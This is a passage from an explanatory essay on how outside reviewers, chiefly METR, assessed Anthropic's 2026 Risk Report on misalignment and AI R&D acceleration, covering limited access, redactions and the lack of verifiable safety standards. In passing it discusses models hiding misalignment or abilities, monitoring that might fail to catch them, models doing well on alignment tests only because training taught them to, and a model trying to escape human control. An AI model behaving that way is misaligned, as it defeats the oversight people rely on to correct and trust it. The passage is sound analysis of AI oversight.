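A review from October 2026 shows how outsiders currently assess such a developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low in its models. The argument consists of eight main claims with verdicts such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". For example, the report claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

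One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. A formal proof couldn't use this inference, but it is a reasonable judgement if the new models resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. One limitation Anthropic lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

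Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

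The reason for the verdict matters for later updates. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, an update that makes it more capable weakens the argument, even if the safeguards stay the same. The report covered models as of 15 July 2026, and Anthropic released a newer model, Opus 5, after that date, so the October review couldn't settle whether the models in use by then were safe.

A year earlier, Anthropic had tried to deal with this problem by arguing that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is similar to a medical change plan, except that no regulator approves the scope or penalises a company that exceeds it.

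Reviewers have since gained better access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, according to a Japanese report (Akinai, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data to examine a different danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

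Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to indicate what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

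More access alone wouldn't turn such reviews into verification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. The maker of the tuberculosis program can agree with the FDA on a minimum sensitivity before it retrains, but an auditor of a frontier developer has no comparable number to check after each update.
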